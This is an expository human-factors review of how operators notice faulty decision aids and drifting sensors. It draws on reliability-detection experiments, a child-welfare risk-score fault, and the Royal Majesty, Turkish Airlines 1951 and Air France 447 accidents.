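Li and Li, in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, distinguish several ways controllers miss a visual warning, including looking at it without seeing it and misinterpreting it. In the pump room, a worker might glance at the hand-held monitor without registering the 12, or read it correctly and assume that the monitor was wrong. More reminders to look would help neither worker, because the first needs a more noticeable display and the second needs a reason to take the monitor seriously.

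People may look at a cue without using it. In Morar's first experiment, the less accurate students looked at nearly all the panels in a typical trial but rarely challenged a mismatched ramp. Morar notes that they may have looked over the relevant information without taking it in. Participants in the life-support experiments also opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

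A longer look is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that the person considers a reading important, finds it hard to understand or expects to find something that isn't there. In Morar's experiment, both groups' longest looks were at the panel with the recommendation. It was the only panel that presented its information purely as text, but it also contained the response buttons, so people had to look at it whether or not they were studying the advice. Not looking is ambiguous too, since a person may remember a value from earlier or see a large change in peripheral vision.

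Computers can extract more from eye movements than the number of looks. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, trained a program to sort air traffic controllers' responses to warnings into four types. Their best method reached 80% precision, so about one in five of its classifications was wrong. It is also easier to recognise that someone has missed a warning than that they have accepted a false reading, because a plausible false reading may produce no unusual eye movements.

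Mumaw and Billman consider eye tracking useful, but for reasons like these they warn in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* against using it alone to evaluate how well pilots monitor their instruments. Asking people for their reasons can reveal some of what eye tracking misses, but people may construct reasons after deciding, and pilots in the false-fire experiments remembered cues that had never appeared.

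A better method is to interrupt people immediately after a decision and ask what the readings were, as in the second life-support experiment. In Morar's first experiment, a researcher could have asked which ramp each panel had shown. A student who didn't know would not have taken in the information, while one who named two different ramps would have seen the mismatch and either misunderstood the rule or considered the difference unimportant.

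## Experiments on noticing that an aid has become less reliable

A slowly drifting sensor may never produce a reading or a recommendation that looks wrong. The aid makes mistakes a little more often, and a person can infer the fault only by comparing the aid's recent record with its earlier one. Researchers have studied this by lowering an aid's accuracy without telling users, or by giving different people aids of different accuracy.

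### How few extra errors a small loss produces

An aid whose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% makes, on average, 15 errors in 100 cases instead of 10, or 3 in 20 instead of 2. An aid that falls from 75% to 70% also makes five extra errors per 100 cases, but these are harder to notice because the aid was already making 25.

Chance often produces differences of this size. If errors occur at random, the number of errors in 100 cases has a standard deviation of 3 for the 90% aid and 4.3 for the 75% aid. A person who kept an exact tally for the 90% aid and reported a failure at 15 or more errors in 100 cases would catch a 5-point loss 54% of the time and raise a false alarm 7% of the time when nothing had changed. Catching 90% of such losses with a 5% false-alarm rate would take about 360 cases, or about 680 if the aid started at 75%.

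Gradual drift is even harder to notice. If the aid loses one percentage point of accuracy every 100 cases, someone who compares each hundred with the previous hundred will find only one extra error each time. To notice the decline, they have to remember how the aid performed at the start.

### Scratches on phone screens

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. Tan, Xu and Ma had published the original results earlier the same year, in *Can Humans Timely and Accurately Perceive Silent Failures in Automated Decision Aids?*

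Each participant completed 12 scenarios. In each, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 training trials. During the next 100 trials, they checked its individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had dropped for good. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. Its errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios and misses in the other half.

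The reanalysis records whether each participant had reported a failure by trials 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and fits a curve to these data. The table shows a typical participant's chance of having reported a failure, as estimated from the curve.

| Starting reliability | Loss | By trial 20 | By trial 40 | By trial 60 | By trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 7% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 21% | 40% | 68% |
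| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 49% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 13% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 53% | 79% | 94% |

When the aid's reliability has not dropped, any drop a participant reports is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate after 100 trials was therefore about 31% with the 75% aid and 9% with the 90% aid. Across the whole group, the rates would be nearer 37% and 17%, because a few people who report failures very readily raise the average.

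With the 90% aid, participants reported fewer of the 5-point losses, but they were better at telling a loss from no loss (d′ was about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the 75% aid). They also required more evidence before pressing the button. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who expect an aid to be reliable tend to dismiss its first errors as chance. This can be reasonable, because a good aid's first few errors usually are chance.

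With the 90% aid, the typical participant had 55% hits and 9% false alarms, about the same as the imaginary tally-keeper's 54% and 7%. Weak evidence rather than inattention may therefore explain many of the drops in reliability that participants missed. The comparison is rough because participants had only a short training phase to learn the aid's normal reliability and could report a failure at any time. Also, if the researchers fixed the number of errors in each scenario instead of letting it vary, a perfect tally would have had a hit rate well above 54%.

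Participants differed widely in how readily they reported a failure. If the aid stayed 90% reliable, someone one standard deviation more willing to report a failure than the typical participant would have a false-alarm rate of 39%, and someone one standard deviation less willing would have a rate of about 1%. A difference of one standard deviation in willingness changes the chance of a report about as much as a 4-point drop in the aid's reliability.

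Losses were also far more common than they would be at work, since the aid got worse in two-thirds of the scenarios. If only one run in ten contained a 5-point loss and people kept reporting at the same rates, 42% of the failure reports about the 90% aid would be correct, and 20% of those about the 75% aid. People might report failures more cautiously if they knew that losses were rare, but they would then miss more of them.

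The fitted curves combine scenarios in which the aid gave false alarms with those in which it missed scratches. People generally notice an aid's false alarms more readily than its misses, so a loss of reliability that adds only misses, such as that caused by a dulled gas sensor, is probably harder to detect than the table suggests.

### What the detection threshold measures

Tan and colleagues summarise each curve by its detection threshold, the loss at which a participant has a 50% chance of having reported a failure by a given trial. The curve has the form

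ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × loss,

where p is the chance of a report, a reflects how readily people report a failure when nothing has changed, and b is the effect of each point of loss. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the threshold is −a/b. After 100 trials with the 75% aid, a is −0.788 and b is 0.312, which gives a threshold of 2.5 points. For the 90% aid the threshold is 4.6 points. After only 20 trials the thresholds are 18.2 and 15.7 points, but these are extrapolations, since no aid in the experiment lost more than 10.

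A low threshold does not necessarily mean that people detected failures well. Someone who ignored the aid and pressed the button at random in half of the scenarios would have a threshold of zero. The threshold for the 75% aid is low partly because people often reported failures that had not happened. Thresholds also fall over time partly because participants could not withdraw a report, so false reports accumulated.

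The value of b is more informative. After 100 trials, each point of loss raised the odds of a report by 37% with the 75% aid and by 67% with the 90% aid. More time helped people discriminate, as well as giving them more chances to press the button. For a 5-point loss from 90%, d′ rose from about 0.6 after 20 trials to 1.5 after 100.

Tan and colleagues recommend that displays summarise an aid's past performance, so that people can put scattered errors together. A running count would spare users from having to remember errors, but 100 cases would still be too few to reveal a small loss of reliability. The display would have to cover several hundred.

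### Deciding after a handful of cases

People who choose how long to watch may stop far too early. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The arm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Once a student indicated that they understood how accurate the arm was, its accuracy either stayed the same or switched to another of these levels. The student then watched until they felt confident about its accuracy this time, and reported whether it had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

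Students typically decided after seeing the arm sort five to seven objects. They were right in 67% of trials with a 50-point change, 48% with a 25-point change and 36% with no change. Guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. They watched for about the same length of time whether the change was large, small or absent.

Furuya and colleagues compare these results with what a person could achieve by counting. An arm that improves from 50% to 75% will sort at least four of six objects correctly 83% of the time, yet students recognised this improvement in only half of the trials. But this comparison makes counting look better than it is, because six objects are too few for any method to work well. An arm that stays at 50% will also sort at least four of six correctly 34% of the time, and two or fewer another 34% of the time. Someone who counted would therefore recognise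 an unchanged arm only 31% of the time, not much better than the students' 23%.

Students who watched longer were right more often, though they may also have been more attentive. Tan's participants were much slower to report a change, perhaps because they could keep working without giving an answer, while Furuya's students had to answer to finish each trial.

### Estimating an aid's reliability from experience

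*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examines how well people estimate a decision aid's reliability as their exposure to it and the salience of its errors vary. It assesses both the sensitivity and the calibration of the estimates. People can be sensitive to differences in reliability even when their estimates are poorly calibrated. Someone who rates a 90% reliable aid at 80% and an 85% reliable aid at 75% is wrong about both but has noticed the difference. Sensitivity matters more for detecting a faulty sensor. Skitka's students, who rated a 94% reliable aid at 82%, could still have noticed if it got worse.

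Exposure to the aid should matter because short records are misleading. The observed accuracy of a 90% aid typically differs from its true reliability by about 7 points after 20 cases and by about 3 points after 100. The salience of errors should matter because people can count only the errors they notice. If a person notices half of an aid's errors, a fall from 90% to 85% looks like a fall from 95% to 92.5%. An aid that stays at 90% would show the same apparent fall if its errors became easier to see and the person began to notice three-quarters of them instead of half.

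Tan and colleagues cite experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people updated their estimates of an aid's reliability from experience, but the estimates often lagged behind its true reliability. Some lag is hard to avoid. If a person keeps a running estimate and moves it 1% of the way towards each new result, counted as 100% when the aid is right and 0% when it is wrong, the estimate will cover only 18% of a sudden drop within 20 cases and 63% within 100. If the person moves it by 5% each time, it will cover 64% of the drop within 20 cases, but chance alone will then make it vary by about 5 points, as much as the drop they are trying to detect.

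Ratings of trust are a less direct measure of whether people notice a change in reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of 10 points, and participants rated their trust every ten trials. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* predicted from an earlier experiment that trust would decline whether reliability rose or fell, because people who start with a poor aid may not come to trust it as it improves. If so, falling trust does not show that a person has noticed a loss of reliability.

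### Checking each case instead of counting errors

An alternative to keeping a long record is to show people enough of the aid's reasoning that they can find its errors one at a time. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested this with 193 people and an earlier version of the uncrewed-vehicle task. Each person completed 120 missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Reliability never changed during a session, so the experiment shows how people work with a good or a poor aid, but not whether they notice one getting worse.

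All participants saw the aid's final scores for the two vehicles, and half also saw which conditions, such as storms, the aid had included and how much each had changed the scores. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate. That judgment is unusually close to finding a faulty input, because some of the aid's mistakes again came from leaving out a relevant condition.

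With the simpler display, people with the less reliable aid were less likely than people with the more reliable one to both accept correct advice and correctly judge the aid's information. With the fuller display, the two groups did about equally well. The less reliable aid more often gave correct advice based on wrong information, which could have made the judgement harder. But Gegoff and colleagues found the same pattern in the 90 missions that were identical for both groups.

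The fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. With the 90% reliable aid, they rejected 65% of it using the fuller display and 67% using the simpler one. With the 65% reliable aid and the fuller display, they rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the extra information less closely when the aid was usually right. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 65% and 76% was significant only in a planned comparison that appears to be one-sided, and the 90% reliable aid gave each person at most 12 pieces of wrong advice.

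People trusted the 90% aid more, with an average rating of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 2.3. They received feedback after every mission, so they could have learned this from experience. But the researchers had also described one aid as "highly reliable" and the other as "only reasonably reliable", which may account for some of the difference.

### Why a drifting sensor is a different problem

These researchers all changed how often an aid was right. None altered a physical sensor, and a real fault would produce a different pattern of errors. Suppose the three pump-room sensors gradually come to read 20% too low. The aid then gives wrong advice only when the true concentration is between 10 and 12.5 ppm, and each error sends a worker into a dangerous room. If the concentration is in that range on one morning in 100, the aid's reliability falls by one percentage point, which nobody could detect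 by counting errors over a few months.

The worker may not learn that an error has occurred. Tan's participants could check each screen for scratches themselves, and Gegoff's received feedback after every mission, but a worker who goes in at 11 ppm and comes out unharmed may count the aid's advice as correct. Workers would therefore probably detect a fault of this kind less often than participants detected faults in these experiments. The experiments also tested only whether people noticed that the aid had become worse or that its information was wrong. A worker who noticed a change would still have to trace it to the sensors.

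A drifting sensor leaves a cue that a programmed drop in accuracy doesn't, because its readings are wrong even when the aid's advice is right. If the hand-held monitor reads 5 ppm on a morning when the wall sensors average 4, the aid's advice to enter is still correct. But if the same gap appears morning after morning, the worker has evidence of drift before the aid makes an error.

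## Records from systems in use

Researchers cannot ethically plant a dead sensor in a working airliner or a wrong score in a real child-protection case, so for evidence from outside the laboratory they depend on faults that occur in normal use and on records that may not show how people responded. A log of many decisions can show how often people departed from wrong advice, though usually not what they noticed. An accident report reconstructs in great detail what people could see and do, but it covers a single case that ended badly.

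### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a decision aid, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A technical fault, discovered later, made some of the tool's scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how experienced staff treat bad advice in real cases.

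The tool's inputs are database records, not sensor reports. They cover past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for the people connected with a call. For each child, two models estimate the chance that officials will place the child outside the home and the chance of another call. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest. The score measures risk, so a 20 means that the predicted risk is in the top twentieth, and the screen does not show how reliable that prediction is. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

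The scores were wrong mainly because live database queries sometimes returned 0 for a count or a yes/no item that should have had another value. The model's inputs could therefore show no history for a family with a long one. Zero is an ordinary value for many of these items, so the fault resembled a gas sensor stuck at zero in a room that usually has clean air.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the inputs and scores to find out what staff should have seen. Most of the scores shown matched the recalculated ones or came very close. The recalculation was an imperfect standard because it also picked up real changes in the records since the call, such as a different adult being named as the perpetrator. The researchers expect these changes to have had less effect than the faulty queries, but the changes could still make staff look better at spotting errors than they were. For example,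 if an investigation added damaging information to a family's record, the recalculated score would rise, and it would look as though staff had spotted an underestimate when they chose to investigate.

The data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those that had no score, that the law required staff to investigate, or that concerned an open investigation. Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it wrongly labelled mandatory, so they rejected 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones. If no more than a third of the labels were wrong, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.2 to 0.4. But this measure is unfair to the staff, because rejecting a correct label was not necessarily a mistake. They also had to consider what the caller had told them, any recent investigation, and the county's resources.

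Staff responded better to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Scores that were too high produced no such clear difference, except at the top of the scale.

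Staff investigated families who should have had a mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is a little hard to believe, because staff investigated 58% of such families before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards. If they recognised the unlabelled cases from the call and the files alone, the rate for those cases should have stayed nearer 58%. Staff may have learned from the tool which kinds of history matter, the badly underestimated cases may have been too few for a precise estimate, or the recalculation may have favoured families whom staff had investigated.

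Whatever the exact size of the effect, staff had good information to check the score against. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's data system, which still held the correct history that the tool had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not vary any of these conditions, and they ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

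Staff could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong. Suppose a worker always gives some weight to the score, the call and the files. When a faulty query lowers the score, the files still point to a high risk, so the worker investigates more often than the score alone would suggest. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe no worker who traced a bad score to missing records. They suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although a convenient summary might have discouraged them from opening the original files. As with the reconnaissance robot, people can make better decisions than a faulty aid recommends without finding out what is wrong with it.

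### A cruise ship that lost its satellites

Like the worker at the pump-room door, the crews in the next three accidents had to tell from other evidence that a reading was false. But the automation steered or set the engines itself instead of making a recommendation for the crew to accept or reject, and no display gave a probability.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles west of its planned route. Nobody was hurt. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, traces the ship's false position reading to a loose cable.

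The cable between the ship's GPS antenna and receiver came apart about an hour into the voyage. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed. The estimate left out the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error reached 17 miles in 33 hours, an average of only about half a mile an hour, so it resembled the error of a drifting sensor.

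The receiver marked its estimated positions as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or an unchanging position. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions and kept the estimated position on the planned line while the ship drifted off it.

The autopilot calculated a separate dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. While the GPS was receiving satellite signals, this compared two different sources. Once the cable had failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed all the way to the shoal and the alarm did not sound.

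The equipment gave only faint signs of the change. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR", for an invalid satellite solution and dead reckoning, in small characters on a screen about 3 inches high. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected the external alarm that could have repeated the warning loudly. The console showed no change, and its map placed the ship within 200 metres of the planned route. The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them, although they had gone to that receiver every hour for coordinates to plot on the chart. The NTSB concludes that they apparently read the numbers without paying attention to the letters beside them.

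The ship's surroundings provided much stronger evidence as it approached land.

| Time on 10 June | Cue | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appeared where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes was due | The chief officer took it for the buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |
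| About 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position far from the lanes | Nobody on the bridge is known to have answered the call |
| By about 22:00 | The second buoy did not appear | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and took no action |
| About 22:20 | The ship veered unexpectedly | The second officer took over the steering, and the master ran to the bridge |

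The master switched on a second radar with a longer range, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. He had the receivers checked only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles.

The chief officer's mistake is understandable, because a buoy at the expected time, bearing and distance is good evidence that a ship is on course. This one, however, probably marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer had less excuse. He told the master he had seen the second buoy when he had not, and later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on its route and the radar might have missed the buoy. He used the false GPS position to dismiss the buoy's absence, which was evidence that the position was wrong.

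The best instrument for a cross-check was Loran-C, a separate system that finds a position from land-based radio stations. It was working and showed the ship's actual position at the shoal. Early in the voyage it might not have helped much, because officers expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, and the ship would have taken an hour or two to drift that far off course. Near the US coast they expected the two systems to agree within about 500 metres, and the actual error was more than fifty times that.

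The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. If the drift was even roughly steady, the difference by then should have been well over ten miles. The NTSB concludes that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems. Like the pilots in the simulator who remembered cues that had never appeared, people involved in an accident may report inaccurately what they checked.

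The master required hourly plots on a paper chart, but his officers took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart would match the electronic map whether or not the GPS was right. The shallow-water alarm should have been set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. The NTSB estimates that an alarm set to 3 metres might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

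The crew also expected GPS faults to be obvious, because when the signal had degraded on earlier trips, the map had usually jumped about and the position alarm had sounded. This time neither happened, which gave them reason to believe that there was no fault. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of reading the receiver's status.

### An airliner whose altimeter read minus eight feet

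On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit. The plane's left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground, had indicated −8 feet when the plane was nearly 2,000 feet up.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains why the aircraft's systems accepted a height reading of −8 feet. The altimeter's computer labels each reading as usable or unusable. A height of −8 feet is impossible, since an aircraft standing on the ground reads between −2 and −6 feet, but it lies within the system's display range of −20 to 2,500 feet, so the computer labelled it usable. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, takes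 its height from the left altimeter and switches to the right one only if the left reading is labelled unusable.

The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it does in the last moments of a landing, because its height reading was below 27 feet and the flaps were extended. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and kept the aircraft on the descent path by raising the nose further and further as the speed fell.

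The pilots saw no fault warning. The captain's display showed −8 feet and the first officer's showed the correct height. Both showed the autothrottle's status as "RETARD". Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, points out that the same word appears during an ordinary descent at idle thrust. The autothrottle continues to protect the aircraft's speed in that descent, but not in landing mode. The display correctly showed what the autothrottle was doing at that moment, but the pilots could not tell from it what the autothrottle would do next.

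Unlike the officers on the *Royal Majesty*, this crew had noticed the faulty sensor. The left altimeter had been giving false readings since shortly after take-off from Istanbul, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*. Investigators could not establish whether the pilots knew then, but Dekker found that they discussed the problem during the descent towards Amsterdam. They were using the right-hand autopilot and flight computer, which have their own altimeter, and Dekker argues that their training would have led them to think this protected them from the fault. The manuals did not explain that the autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot they chose. To protect themselves, the pilots also needed to know which systems used the faulty altimeter.

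The approach also hid the effect of the fault. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal descent path, and the pilots wanted idle thrust because they had to descend and slow down at the same time. Dekker calculates that the aircraft behaved as they expected for about 70 seconds. After that, the evidence of trouble was that the aircraft did not stop slowing down when it should have.

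According to a timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the aircraft was at 750 feet and flying below the selected 144 knots at 10:25:23. The pilots then had several accurate cues. Their displays showed the speed, the frame around it began to flash at 126 knots, and the artificial horizon showed the nose much too high. They reacted only at 10:25:47, at 460 feet, when the control columns started to shake to warn that the wings were about to lose lift.

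The crew noticed the problem but did not correct it in time. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle. Someone pushed them fully forward nine seconds after the first warning, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

The Dutch Safety Board and Dekker disagree about how to interpret the 24 seconds in which the speed was too low. The Board lists a failure to monitor speed and pitch among the causes. It stresses that the crew were still working through the landing checklist below 1,000 feet, the height at which the airline's rules required them to break off an unfinished approach in poor visibility. A crew that had finished its preparations would have had time to watch the speed. Dekker finds no persuasive sign in the cockpit recording that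 the approach was rushed, and argues that people are bad at noticing the absence of a change, especially when the automation has so far done what they wanted. Telling pilots to watch the speed more closely would also leave in place a design in which a single false reading can cut the thrust.

These positions are compatible. The correct airspeed was displayed in front of the pilots, so better monitoring could have saved the flight. But they had no particular reason to expect a problem with the airspeed, because they believed they had already dealt with the faulty altimeter.

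### An airliner that lost its airspeed

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The Airbus A330 measured its airspeed with three forward-facing probes. France's air-accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes briefly at about 35,000 feet. Having three probes gives little protection against a cause that can affect all of them at once. The airspeed displayed on the captain's side fell from about 275 knots to 60.

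The automation responded very differently from that of the other two vehicles. When the measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilots knew almost immediately that something was wrong, and about eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said they had lost the speeds. But none of the messages on the central display identified unreliable airspeed as the common cause.

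The crew's response was the more dangerous problem. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute of the first fault. The altimeters showed a rapid fall, the nose was unusually high, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

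The stall warning became misleading. It depended on the measured angle between the wing and the airflow, and the computers rejected that measurement when the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the indicated speed rose, the measurement became valid and the warning started again, which made the correct action seem wrong. A crew that had just seen its airspeed readings fail also had some reason to doubt the other warnings.

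The crew of flight 447 found the faulty readings within seconds, and the crew of flight 1951 found theirs minutes before the crash. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* found theirs only after the ship had grounded. Both aircraft crashed even though their crews had found the fault early. Experiments that end when a participant correctly reports a fault don't test what people do after finding it, which is where both aircrews failed.

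### Why accidents give no detection rate

All three crews failed to prevent an accident, but this says nothing about how often crews fail, because investigators rarely write a full report on a flight whose crew noticed a bad reading and landed safely. The number of accidents depends on three quantities:

accidents = faults × share of faults missed × share of missed faults that end in an accident.

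A rate of one accident per 1,000 faults could mean that crews missed one fault in 1,000 and every miss was fatal, or that they missed half of the faults and one miss in 500 was fatal. Accident reports don't show how often crews missed faults or how often a miss was fatal.

The investigation of Flight 1951 is unusual because the Dutch Safety Board also examined flights that didn't crash. Recorded data from the same aircraft contained 148 false radio heights in 1,143 flights over ten months. On two earlier flights, a false height had triggered the autothrottle's landing mode, as it did at Amsterdam. The crews of those two flights did not enter the fault in the technical log because they could not reproduce it on the ground or it had not recurred on the return flight.

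The airline's records list 16 reported radio altimeter faults for this aircraft over a slightly longer period. If each report concerned one false height, the crews reported at most about one in nine. This reporting rate doesn't measure how often the pilots noticed a false height. Some of the false heights were above 2,500 feet, where the display shows no radio height, so the pilots had nothing to notice. They may have overlooked others, or seen them and thought them too minor to write down. Telling these possibilities apart would have required asking the pilots soon after each flight.

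The hotline data include every eligible call, whether or not the score was right, so they provide the denominator that accident reports lack. But they record decisions, not what staff noticed. Accident reports can show that a correct instrument was within reach and that nobody acted on it. This is valuable evidence of how a false reading goes uncorrected, but it is harder to establish why nobody acted. Dekker warns that data about what people did never fully establish why they did it, and that knowing the outcome makes the missed cues look more obvious than they were. For example, a red light on the horizon stands out more in a table of missed warnings than it does to a watch officer, who sees many lights that don't indicate a problem.

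Missing reports can also mislead the people who decide whether a fault is dangerous. In 2004 Boeing reviewed two incidents in which negative radio heights triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, it concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. For 2008 it received 15 reports of false heights that affected the automatic flight system in this family of 737s, and estimated that false heights without a fault warning had occurred 456 times. Even that estimate looks low compared with the 148 false heights on a single aircraft, although the two counts may use different definitions. A manufacturer that relies on pilots' reports learns mainly about the faults pilots notice, so it has little evidence of how many they miss.
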